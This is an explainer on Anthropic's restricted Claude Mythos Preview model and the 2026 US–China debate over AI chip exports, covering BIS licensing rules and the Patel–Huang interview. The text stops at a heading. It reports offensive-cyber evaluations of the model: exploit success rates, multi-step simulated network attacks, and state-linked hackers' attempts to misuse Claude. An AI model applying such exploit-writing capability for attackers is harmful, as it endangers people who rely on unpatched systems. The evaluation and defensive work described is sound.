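# Claude Mythos Preview in US–China Relations and the Chip Export Debate

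## What Claude Mythos Preview is, and what the chip rules said when it appeared

Claude Mythos Preview is an AI model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It is unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic therefore chose not to release it to the public and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before other developers produced similarly capable models. People soon cited the announcement in disputes over whether American companies should sell advanced AI chips to China and whether the US and Chinese governments should agree on limits for AI.

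The US rules on those chip sales were less than three months old at the time. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, made it possible for Chinese buyers to obtain the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia. Until then BIS had almost entirely barred its sale to China.

### The announcement

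Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model from Anthropic that reads and writes text, including computer code. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they had not explicitly trained it for security work, and that its skill there followed from general gains in programming, reasoning and working unsupervised. This is awkward for governments because a developer anywhere who makes a model better at ordinary programming may also make it better at attacking computer systems.

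In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic's staff had the model search widely used software for flaws. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that it found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, 27 years old, let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls and other critical equipment. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many services use to handle video; automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found several flaws that together gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three had fixed these flaws by launch day.

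Earlier models could also find flaws, but Mythos Preview was a larger advance in writing exploits, which are working ways to attack through a flaw. Carlini and colleagues had asked Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times.

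The figure of "thousands" is based on the assumption that the model's other reports are about as good as the 198 that professional reviewers had checked by hand. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those and came within one level of it in 98%. Outsiders could not check for themselves in April, since Anthropic withheld the details because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. For many of the flaws it published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that it could later prove what it had known.

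*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, supports the same conclusion. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

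### Why a flaw serves attacker and defender alike

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when someone first uses it. A defender who finds one reports it to the software's maintainers, who release a patch, while an attacker keeps it secret and uses it to break in. Both find the flaw through the same search, and Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that make Claude Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

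Who benefits then depends on speed. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy, described a race between attackers who know of a flaw and defenders who must identify it, fix it and distribute the fix. Defenders have more to do, because a patch protects only the machines on which someone installs it. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, added in the same discussion that some critical infrastructure runs for months or years between updates. Some old programs no longer have anyone to maintain them.

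Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They cite the precedent of the fuzzer, a tool that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could gain in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. Their long-run forecast is optimistic, and they work for the company that made the model. But the case for restricting access at first depends on the short-term danger, not on that forecast.

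### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders the model first. Besides itself, Anthropic named eleven launch partners, which were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Nvidia is the main seller of the chips in dispute. No Chinese company was on the list. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

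Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. They may use the model only for defensive work. Anthropic committed to reporting publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose.

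Anthropic explained the restriction in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. It wrote that the abilities that make Mythos Preview valuable to defenders could also speed up attacks if the model were broadly available. General release would have to wait for safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic added that its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to hold the model back. The restriction was therefore voluntary and did not bind other developers.

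Anthropic was a party to the argument over China from the first day. It named China, along with Iran, North Korea and Russia, as a source of state-sponsored cyberattacks, and argued that the new abilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They include suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity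 program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

In the June post, Anthropic also forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The forecast covers AI companies in general, and American rivals alone could fulfil it. It therefore doesn't estimate the American head start that people on every side of the chip debate argue about, which is the time Chinese developers take to match a capability after American developers reach it.

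The arguments of April and May 2026 concern Mythos Preview, not two later models with similar names. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, also for selected users, and that Claude Fable 5 is the broadly available version, with dual-use cyber work blocked.

### Compute, and what a border can stop

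Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI models. The amount depends on the number of chips, their speed and memory, and the network that connects them. Training is building a model from data, and inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or examine a program for flaws.

Inference matters a great deal in security work because finding flaws is a search. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The AI Security Institute likewise found that the model got further in simulated attacks when it had more tokens to work with, up to the test's limit of 100 million. If two countries had equally good models, the one with many more chips would therefore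 be stronger, because it could search more software and search it more thoroughly.

Governments control chips because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. Algorithms spread through published papers and engineers who move abroad, and a finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy. Advanced chips, by contrast, can be made in very few factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative of comparable scale or quality. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also counts export controls among the few tools that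 can stop a build-up of compute before it happens.

The US controls still have gaps. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they depend on several abilities that they do not provide. Officials would have to know who uses a chip after its sale, and for what. They would also have to detect diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden buyer, often through a third country, and prevent remote access, in which a customer uses chips in a data centre abroad over a network without importing them.

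Better algorithms also weaken chip controls, because they let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that developers with more compute will very likely stay ahead anyway, and can use their stronger models for defence. This is a sound argument for using controls to keep a lead, but a much weaker one for using them to keep a rival permanently below a fixed level of capability, such as that of Mythos Preview.

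### The export rules in force that April

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Exporters apply for licences, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat each class of application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses applications by default. Some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application and may still refuse it.

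The US controls on advanced AI chips date from October 2022. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, they denied China the chips, the machinery and software for making them, and the components for building that machinery. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market whose connections to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to these chips by using new measures of performance, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces these changes into 2025, when the Trump administration first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August, approved its sale on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.

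President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. This chip belongs to the Hopper generation, which is older than Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, but it suits both large-scale training and inference. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave the decision legal form on 15 January. For exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the chip was already on sale in the United States and stayed under two technical limits. Its total processing performance, a score that combines speed with numerical precision, must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth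 below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and the MI325X, from Nvidia's competitor AMD, meet both. The exporter must also:

- report the chip's specifications and how many units it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- show that the sale will delay no American order and take no factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- keep total exports of the product to China and Macau, by processing performance, to at most 50% of what it has shipped for use in the United States;
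- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, and that no prohibited party will receive them or use them remotely;
- obtain and submit the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers;
- list intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia or six other named places;
- verify, if the buyer rents out computing power, that it will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or give prohibited parties remote access to them;
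- describe the physical security at the buyer's site;
- have an independent laboratory in the United States review every shipment, for which a sample from each batch is enough.

The laboratory test also makes the chips subject to a tariff, because they are made in Taiwan and must be imported to be tested in the United States. A presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25% tariff on such imports. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether this is lawful, since the 2018 act forbids fees in connection with export licences.

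The United States still refused by default to license exports of chips above the limits, including Blackwell. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the same default applied to re-exports from third countries and to sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s shipped to Shanghai than to Singapore. Tang and Tran described renting chips through cloud services as a path of least resistance for restricted buyers, because no dedicated controls covered it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring such rentals under export law.

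Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimated that the rules permitted exports of just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They also doubted that American officials could audit compliance with the conditions once the chips were in China, and noted reports that Beijing was approving imports only selectively.

### Dates to follow

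- **12 April 2026:** Schneider (2026), in *Claude Mythos and National Power*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, asks Buchanan and Sulmeyer whether Mythos is the atomic bomb of cybersecurity.
- **15 April 2026:** The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel publishes an interview with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in which they argue over chip sales to China.
- **May 2026:** Donald Trump meets Xi Jinping and afterwards speaks of "guardrails" for AI.
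- **12 June 2026:** A US government review of Claude Mythos 5 begins, by the account in Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Confirms Claude Mythos 5 Redeployment for US Critical Infrastructure Organizations*.
- **21 August 2026:** Anthropic makes Claude Mythos 5 available to more defenders through its code-scanning product.
- **6 October 2026:** Anthropic announces that Glasswing members will move into a wider access programme for security professionals.

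## The case for withholding chips: keep a head start for defenders

Dwarkesh Patel began the China part of his interview with Jensen Huang by saying that he did not know whether selling AI chips to China was a good idea, and that he likes to play devil's advocate with his guests. When he interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of export controls, he asked why America and China could not both have very powerful AI. Huang wants to sell chips to China, so Patel argued for withholding them.

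He made the argument piecemeal, over more than half an hour of back and forth. Put in order, it runs:

1. Compute is an input to models like Claude Mythos Preview. A developer with more of it can train a better model.
2. American developers have more compute than Chinese ones, and so they reached this level first.
3. Because an American company arrived first, it could give the model to defenders, who could repair their software before the capability spread.
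4. A trained model is more dangerous the more copies of it an attacker can run, so chips still matter once training is over.
5. Any extra compute sold to China therefore shortens the American head start or enlarges the threat that follows it.

### Compute and who arrives first

Patel cited estimates that China has about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, because controls on chipmaking machinery keep Chinese factories on an older manufacturing process. He accepted that a Chinese company could eventually train a model like Mythos Preview, but he was concerned about who would do so first.

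Huang replied that China has half the world's AI researchers and plenty of spare electricity. Patel took both points as reasons not to sell, because researchers need compute to be productive and a country with spare power can use every chip it buys. He noted that leaders of Chinese AI companies, including the founder of DeepSeek, had named compute as their bottleneck.

The theory behind keeping a head start for defenders is older than Mythos Preview. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued that as algorithms become more efficient, reaching a given level of performance takes less training compute, so more developers can do it. But the developers with the most compute also benefit from better algorithms, so they keep reaching new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. The researchers suggested using this lead time for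 defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models could exploit them.

A rough calculation converts a compute advantage into a head start. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every *h* months, and one country has *R* times as much compute as another, the country with less reaches that capability *h* × log₂*R* months later. In image recognition, the halving time was nine months between 2012 and 2022, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. With that figure and Patel's ratio of ten to one, the head start is about 30 months. If the country with less compute doubles its stock, the head start falls by nine months, to 21.

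The calculation treats each country as a single developer and assumes that both have equally good algorithms, so its results in months are only illustrative. Estimates of the real gap in 2026 were much smaller. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber*, reported Amodei's 5 May guess that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind". At a ten-to-one ratio, this gap would imply either that the halving time was only two to four months or that Chinese developers had ways of catching up that did not depend on their own chips.

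Compute also can't be the whole reason Anthropic was first. Amodei guessed that other leading AI companies were one to three months behind his own, and his American rivals can buy the same chips. But Patel's argument requires only that a developer with more compute tends to reach a given capability sooner.

### Why the argument needs no threshold

Huang repeatedly answered a different claim from Patel's. He said that Patel could be right only if China had no compute at all, that China had already passed the threshold for the danger Patel feared, and that Patel was predicting total defeat if America sold China any chips. Patel replied that he had no threshold in mind and was arguing only that "any marginal compute is helpful".

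Patel is right that his argument is about the effect of each additional chip. In the calculation above, every addition to the smaller stock shortens the head start a little, and there is no threshold at which the danger begins. To show that a sale does not shorten the head start, a seller would have to show that it adds nothing to that stock, for instance because Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, would otherwise have supplied exactly as much. Patel asked Huang why he assumed this, given that Huawei's chips are worse. If Huawei sells everything it can make either way, Nvidia's chips add to the stock.

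The amount of compute China already has still matters, because the head start depends on the ratio between the US and Chinese stocks. A shipment that doubles a small stock takes months off the lead, but the same shipment hardly changes the lead if the stock is already very large. So if Huang is right that China has abundant compute, each sale still shortens the lead, but by less than Patel implied.

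Training a particular model takes some minimum amount of compute at any given time. Once a Chinese developer passes that threshold, more chips no longer affect whether it can build a model like Mythos Preview, but they can still help it experiment faster before the training run, run more copies of the finished model and build the next one sooner.

A marginal argument has no obvious stopping point. Ordinary processors, memory and electricity also help people build AI, as Huang objected, and the United States does not try to keep all of these from China. Patel answered that it does control the technology for making the most advanced memory. That is true, but the fact that governments draw lines somewhere doesn't settle where the line for AI chips should be. The argument establishes that selling chips has a downside. Patel seems to have understood it this way, since he asked Huang to leave the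 benefits aside for a moment and acknowledge the downside. The case for refusing a sale also requires judging that the downside is larger than whatever America gains from the sale.

### A thousand hackers or a million

Patel said that an attacker with a million AI hackers is much more dangerous than one with a thousand. The number depends on how many chips the attacker can use for inference.

The evidence supports Patel's comparison, though it fits a broad campaign better than an attack on a single well-protected system. In tests of hacking skill, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success rates rise by about the same amount each time the number of tokens per attempt doubles. A thousand times as many tokens is about ten doublings, so an attacker who uses them all on one hard target gains only ten modest increases. An attacker who sends copies of the model after different targets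 does much better, because a thousand times as many copies can examine roughly a thousand times as much software.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relayed Drew Breunig's point that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, defenders must spend more on finding them than attackers will spend on exploiting them. On that view, extra chips in China raise the cost of defence in America even if Chinese models get no better. Breunig's rule is too pessimistic for widely used software, where one defender's discovery can protect everyone who installs the patch. It applies better to programs that a single company or utility has written for itself.

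The point about copies also holds if the head start disappears. Pilz and colleagues list industrial espionage among the ways capabilities spread. Someone who steals a model's files avoids the compute needed to train it, but still needs chips to run it. A government worried mainly about theft therefore has more reason to care about inference chips than training chips.

### Amodei, Buchanan and Mowshowitz

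Amodei believes the argument that Patel was trying out. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after the Mythos Preview launch, calls export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment "a major contributor" to America's lead. He wants democracies to share this technology among themselves and deny it to adversaries, and he describes two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step.

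His company made the same case at length on 14 May. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it and could have penetrated critical American infrastructure with it. The paper also responds to the common objection that a shortage of chips will only push Chinese researchers to invent better algorithms. Discovering better algorithms takes many experiments, which require compute, so in Anthropic's view a lead in chips also produces a lead in algorithms.

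Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser, was more cautious about how long export controls would hold others back. He told ChinaTalk that Mythos Preview seemed to have needed a huge amount of compute, and that the controls would limit who could reach its level "for a while", but he wasn't sure how long. He also thought that if the Chinese government had developed such a model first, it would have used it for spying and probably not offered it to defenders.

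Amodei and Buchanan both have an interest in withholding chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would be stronger with more chips, and Buchanan advises Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, which gives him an interest on the other side. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he nevertheless went through the interview point by point and rejected nearly everything Huang said about China.

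His main addition to Patel's case is scarcity. Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so each chip sold to China is one that an American customer does not get. A sale therefore changes the ratio between the two countries by adding to China's compute and reducing America's. The reduction has a fairly small effect on the ratio as long as America is far ahead, although an American company waiting for chips still loses a whole chip. For example, if America has ten units of compute and China has one, a new unit for China lowers the ratio from 10 to 5, and taking that unit from America lowers it further, to 4.5.

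The licensing rule of January 2026 partly meets this objection through its conditions on American orders and factory capacity. Mowshowitz suggests a similar compromise, in which Nvidia would first satisfy Western demand and the two sides could then discuss selling the remainder. He says Huang opposes that sort of arrangement too. But even if such a condition were perfectly enforced, it would protect only the American supply. The Chinese buyer would still get more compute, which was Patel's complaint.

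Mowshowitz also doubts that sales would keep Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia. Beijing wants its own chip industry and has already restricted Nvidia's sales to help it. He expects Beijing to do so again whenever those sales threaten Huawei, so Nvidia could sell in China only while its sales didn't hold Huawei back. This is a good reason to discount the benefit Huang claims, though the prediction about Chinese policy could be wrong.

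His argument is weaker when he says that China had about as much compute as America before the controls and now has a tenth as much, and treats this as proof of the controls' effect. American companies greatly increased their spending on AI chips in the same years, so the gap would have widened somewhat without any controls.

### If the head start is short

Proponents of controls hope for a longer lead than the one Amodei described. Anthropic's paper gives a target of 12 to 24 months. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that a lead of even 12 to 18 months during the critical period is "the whole point of controls".

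A six-month lead still matters when models improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model from a developer six months behind can handle tasks less than half as long as the leader's model can, and one from a developer a year behind can handle tasks about a sixth as long. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend, which AISI warns is not a forecast.

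But if Chinese developers have a tenth of the compute and are only six months behind, limiting their compute may delay them less than Patel's argument suggests. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close by smuggling chips, renting them in data centres abroad, and using distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. None of these involves a licensed sale, so a government that only refused H200 licences would leave open the routes that, by Anthropic's account, matter most. Anthropic wants to close them all, and argues that less compute would also make distillation harder, because a laboratory needs a certain amount of compute to distil effectively.

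No version of the policy keeps the capability away for good. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that the best models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls fast. Something that took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. She was writing about terrorists, and a state with large data centres will match a capability much sooner. She accepts modest delays to lengthen the buffer and thinks export controls are a realistic way to limit who can build the largest clusters, but most of her recommendations concern what defenders should do with the time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi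 and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that the next few years are decisive. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that Amodei's date for transformative AI has already slipped, and that armies took decades to make full use of electricity. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more. The controls may speed up China's own chip industry, and Ding expects tighter controls to undermine cooperation on AI safety.

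This is probably the deepest disagreement in the debate. Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, said that people's reactions to the interview could be predicted from whether they expect AI to surpass humans within a few years. Ding's long timescale may be right for the balance of military power but wrong for the next year of cyberattacks, because an army has to reorganise itself around a new technology, while a state hacking unit can start using a better tool almost at once. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei said on 5 May 2026 that Anthropic had detected the first attempts by Chinese state-linked hackers to use Claude against American technology companies six months earlier.

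### If defenders patch slowly

Patel described Anthropic as holding the model back for about a month while American companies patched their software, but patching takes much longer than that. In early May, Amodei said Anthropic had found tens of thousands of flaws and that only a small fraction had been fixed.

Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. But Firefox has a full-time staff and updates itself on users' machines, and much other software has neither advantage. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk that companies sometimes leave a flaw unfixed even after being told what to fix. Attackers may also be able to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it repairs, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the patch at greater risk.

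Both sides can use slow patching as an argument. If repairs proceed steadily, every extra month of head start means more repaired software, so a slow pace is a reason to want more months. But extra months don't help a system that nobody will repair, because its maker has closed or its owner cannot shut it down for an update. Withholding chips therefore helps most with software that somebody is working on, and its value depends on what governments and companies spend on repairs.

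Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping advanced models from bad actors, whether through export controls or restrictions on the models themselves, may draw money and political attention away from upgrading cyber infrastructure. A government can do both, but officials who believe they have secured a long lead may feel less pressure to use it to improve defenses.

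### If the buyer wants the chips for something else

Most buyers of AI chips are not planning cyberattacks. A Chinese internet company might want H200s to answer customers' questions or recommend products. The January rule also requires confirmation that the chips are not for military or intelligence purposes.

This weakens the link between a given sale and the threat but does not remove it, because chips can substitute for one another. A company that buys H200s for its customer service can move the chips that previously did that work to training. The buyer would be keeping its promise about the new chips, but Chinese developers would still have more compute for a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic's paper describes a similar substitution between countries, in which Chinese manufacturers can export more of their own chips if American chips meet demand inside China.

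How much a chip sale strengthens AI development depends on what the buyer would have done without it. If the company would have taken chips from its researchers to serve customers, the sale lets the researchers keep them. If it would have offered customers a slower service instead, the sale mostly improves that service. Patel's evidence that Chinese laboratories are short of compute makes the first outcome more likely for companies that both serve customers and train leading models, such as Alibaba. That evidence is much less relevant to a hospital or carmaker that trains no such models, so a licensing officer who accepted all of Patel's argument could still reasonably treat those buyers differently.

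## The case for selling chips: Jensen Huang's reply

Jensen Huang wants Nvidia to compete for Chinese customers, but not to sell them everything it makes. He told Patel that nobody was arguing for "all or nothing", and that the United States should have the best chips, get them first and have the most of them. He thinks refusing to sell does little to slow Chinese AI developers and does lasting harm to American industry.

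Huang argues that restricting chip exports does little because China already has enough compute. He says Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that China has plenty of the same. Chinese factories can make 7-nanometre chips, which he compares to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and China has enough spare electricity to make up for weaker chips by running more of them. He gave no figures for the training run, and Ben Buchanan had the opposite impression of it.

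Huang believes the harm comes from giving up the world's second-largest computing market. Huawei would have Chinese customers to itself, and their orders would pay for its growth. Chinese developers would write software for Huawei's chips. Many of them publish open models, which anyone can download and run, so their work would spread to India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. Buyers there would then choose the chips that ran those models best.

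Huang held this position before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire* quotes him warning US lawmakers earlier that if America stepped back, "others will step in". In March 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, he said that having American technology in China was probably the most important strategic issue for the American tech industry. Patel was therefore raising a new objection to a position Huang already held, and Huang often responded to questions about hacking by talking about market share.

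Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling chips to China, whose AI market Huang put at $50 billion in 2025. But licensed H200 shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), so the company has more at stake in future sales than in present ones. Huang's main arguments still deserve an answer on their merits, because they don't depend on trusting him.

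### Better chips that China can do without

Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by claiming that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are much better, but also that Chinese developers would do exactly the same things without Nvidia.

Huang saw no conflict. Without a better choice, he said, "you'll take the only choice you have". Patel replied that better chips provide more compute, which leads to a better model. Huang disagreed, saying Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program and have a richer ecosystem. He then added, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?", and returned to the benefits for America.

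Huang's first answer explains how a company can prefer Nvidia and still buy from Huawei, but it doesn't show that the company does equally well with Huawei's chips. Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip has between a third and a half of the H200's performance, and Huang replied that Chinese buyers "use twice as many". They can do that only if Huawei makes enough chips. Otherwise, when one company buys more, others get fewer.

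The point about programming doesn't help Huang much either. Earlier in the interview, he said that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of a customer's AI model by improving the software it runs on. Doubling a model's speed on the same chips in effect doubles the developer's compute. So if Nvidia's software makes such gains easier to get, that is another way its chips strengthen a Chinese developer.

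Huang's position is consistent, however, if Nvidia's sales replace Huawei's. Suppose Huawei could sell Chinese customers 100 units of computing power, and Nvidia then sells them 50. If every Nvidia sale replaces a Huawei sale, China still ends up with 100 units and Huawei loses half its business. Huang is then right that Chinese developers would have managed without Nvidia and that selling to them holds Huawei back. If no Nvidia sale replaces a Huawei sale, China ends up with 150 units and Huawei loses nothing. Patel is then right about the danger, and America doesn't get a weaker Huawei in return. Real sales fall somewhere in between, and the more they hurt Huawei, the less they add to China's computing power.

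Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the second case. Leaders of Chinese AI companies said they were short of compute, which would be unlikely if Huawei could supply whatever Nvidia did not. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's Chinese competitors could not match the scale of its H20 production. Mowshowitz relays an estimate that Huawei can meet only 1% to 4% of Chinese demand.

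Huang's evidence was that Huawei had just had a record year and that several Chinese chip companies had gone public. This shows that the industry is growing, but there could still be a large shortage. The industry may also be less self-sufficient than it looks. *Moolenaar* (2025), a December 2025 press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, cites evidence that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea.

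Huang's argument could get stronger as Chinese factories expand, because once Huawei has chips to spare, Nvidia's sales would take customers from it. Patel, however, was worried about what he called "these few critical years". Huang replied that this made it all the more important for the world's models to be built on American technology during those years. When Patel asked how that would prevent a cyberattack, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

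### Cars, phones and CUDA

Patel also asked how selling chips now would help America win later. Tesla had sold excellent electric cars in China for years, and Apple had sold excellent phones. Neither locked its customers in, and Chinese manufacturers now dominate both markets.

Huang replied that computing ecosystems are hard to replace, citing x86, the processor design used in most PCs, and Arm, the one used in most phones. "We are not a car," he said, explaining that a driver can change brands from one day to the next. He also said that half the world's AI developers are in China and that America shouldn't give them up.

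Chips do differ from cars, because developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform the company has built up over 20 years. Code written for CUDA runs on several hundred million Nvidia chips, including those in every large cloud service, and moving it to another company's chips takes skilled work. Switching from a Tesla to another car takes no comparable work. Huang answered the comparison with cars but not the one with the iPhone, which is harder for him. The iPhone also has a software platform with many developers, and Chinese phone makers grew anyway.

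Patel's best evidence was that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so a leading developer can evidently use several kinds of chip. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work and that models built on Nvidia's chips run best on them. Earlier he had dismissed Anthropic as "a unique instance, not a trend". But Kantrowitz (2026) points out in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* that Google also built its Gemini models outside Nvidia's ecosystem. He adds that Huang's remark about "mundane" hardware, meant to show that China could manage without Nvidia, suggests that other leading developers could too.

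Huang's account of how Anthropic came to use other chips further weakens the case for lock-in. The company needed billions of dollars early on, more than venture capitalists would provide. Google and Amazon invested the money, and in return Anthropic used their chips. Huang regrets that Nvidia could not make a similar offer. If a rich enough backer can draw a leading developer away from Nvidia, the Chinese government can do the same, and it can also tell companies what to buy. In March, Huang told Stratechery he was not surprised that Beijing was obstructing Nvidia's sales, since China wanted to develop its own technology.

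Lock-in is probably strongest among universities, start-ups and small companies that can't spare engineers to move their code off CUDA, and weakest among the large, well-funded laboratories that might build a Mythos-level model. If Washington wanted to keep Chinese developers on CUDA at the least risk, it would license sales to the smaller users and refuse the big laboratories. It would still have to make sure the chips stayed with those buyers.

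But lock-in doesn't protect anyone from hacking. Patel asked Huang how it would be good if a Chinese company, using Nvidia hardware, reached the next Mythos first and found the flaws in American software. "It's not good," Huang said. "So let's not let it happen."

Huang has long argued that chip sales make Chinese companies dependent on American technology, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). That dependence might give some leverage to Washington, which could threaten to cut off sales. But chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working. The threat would also give Beijing another reason to support Huawei, so the leverage is likely to shrink each time Washington uses it.

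### Open models and a Chinese standard

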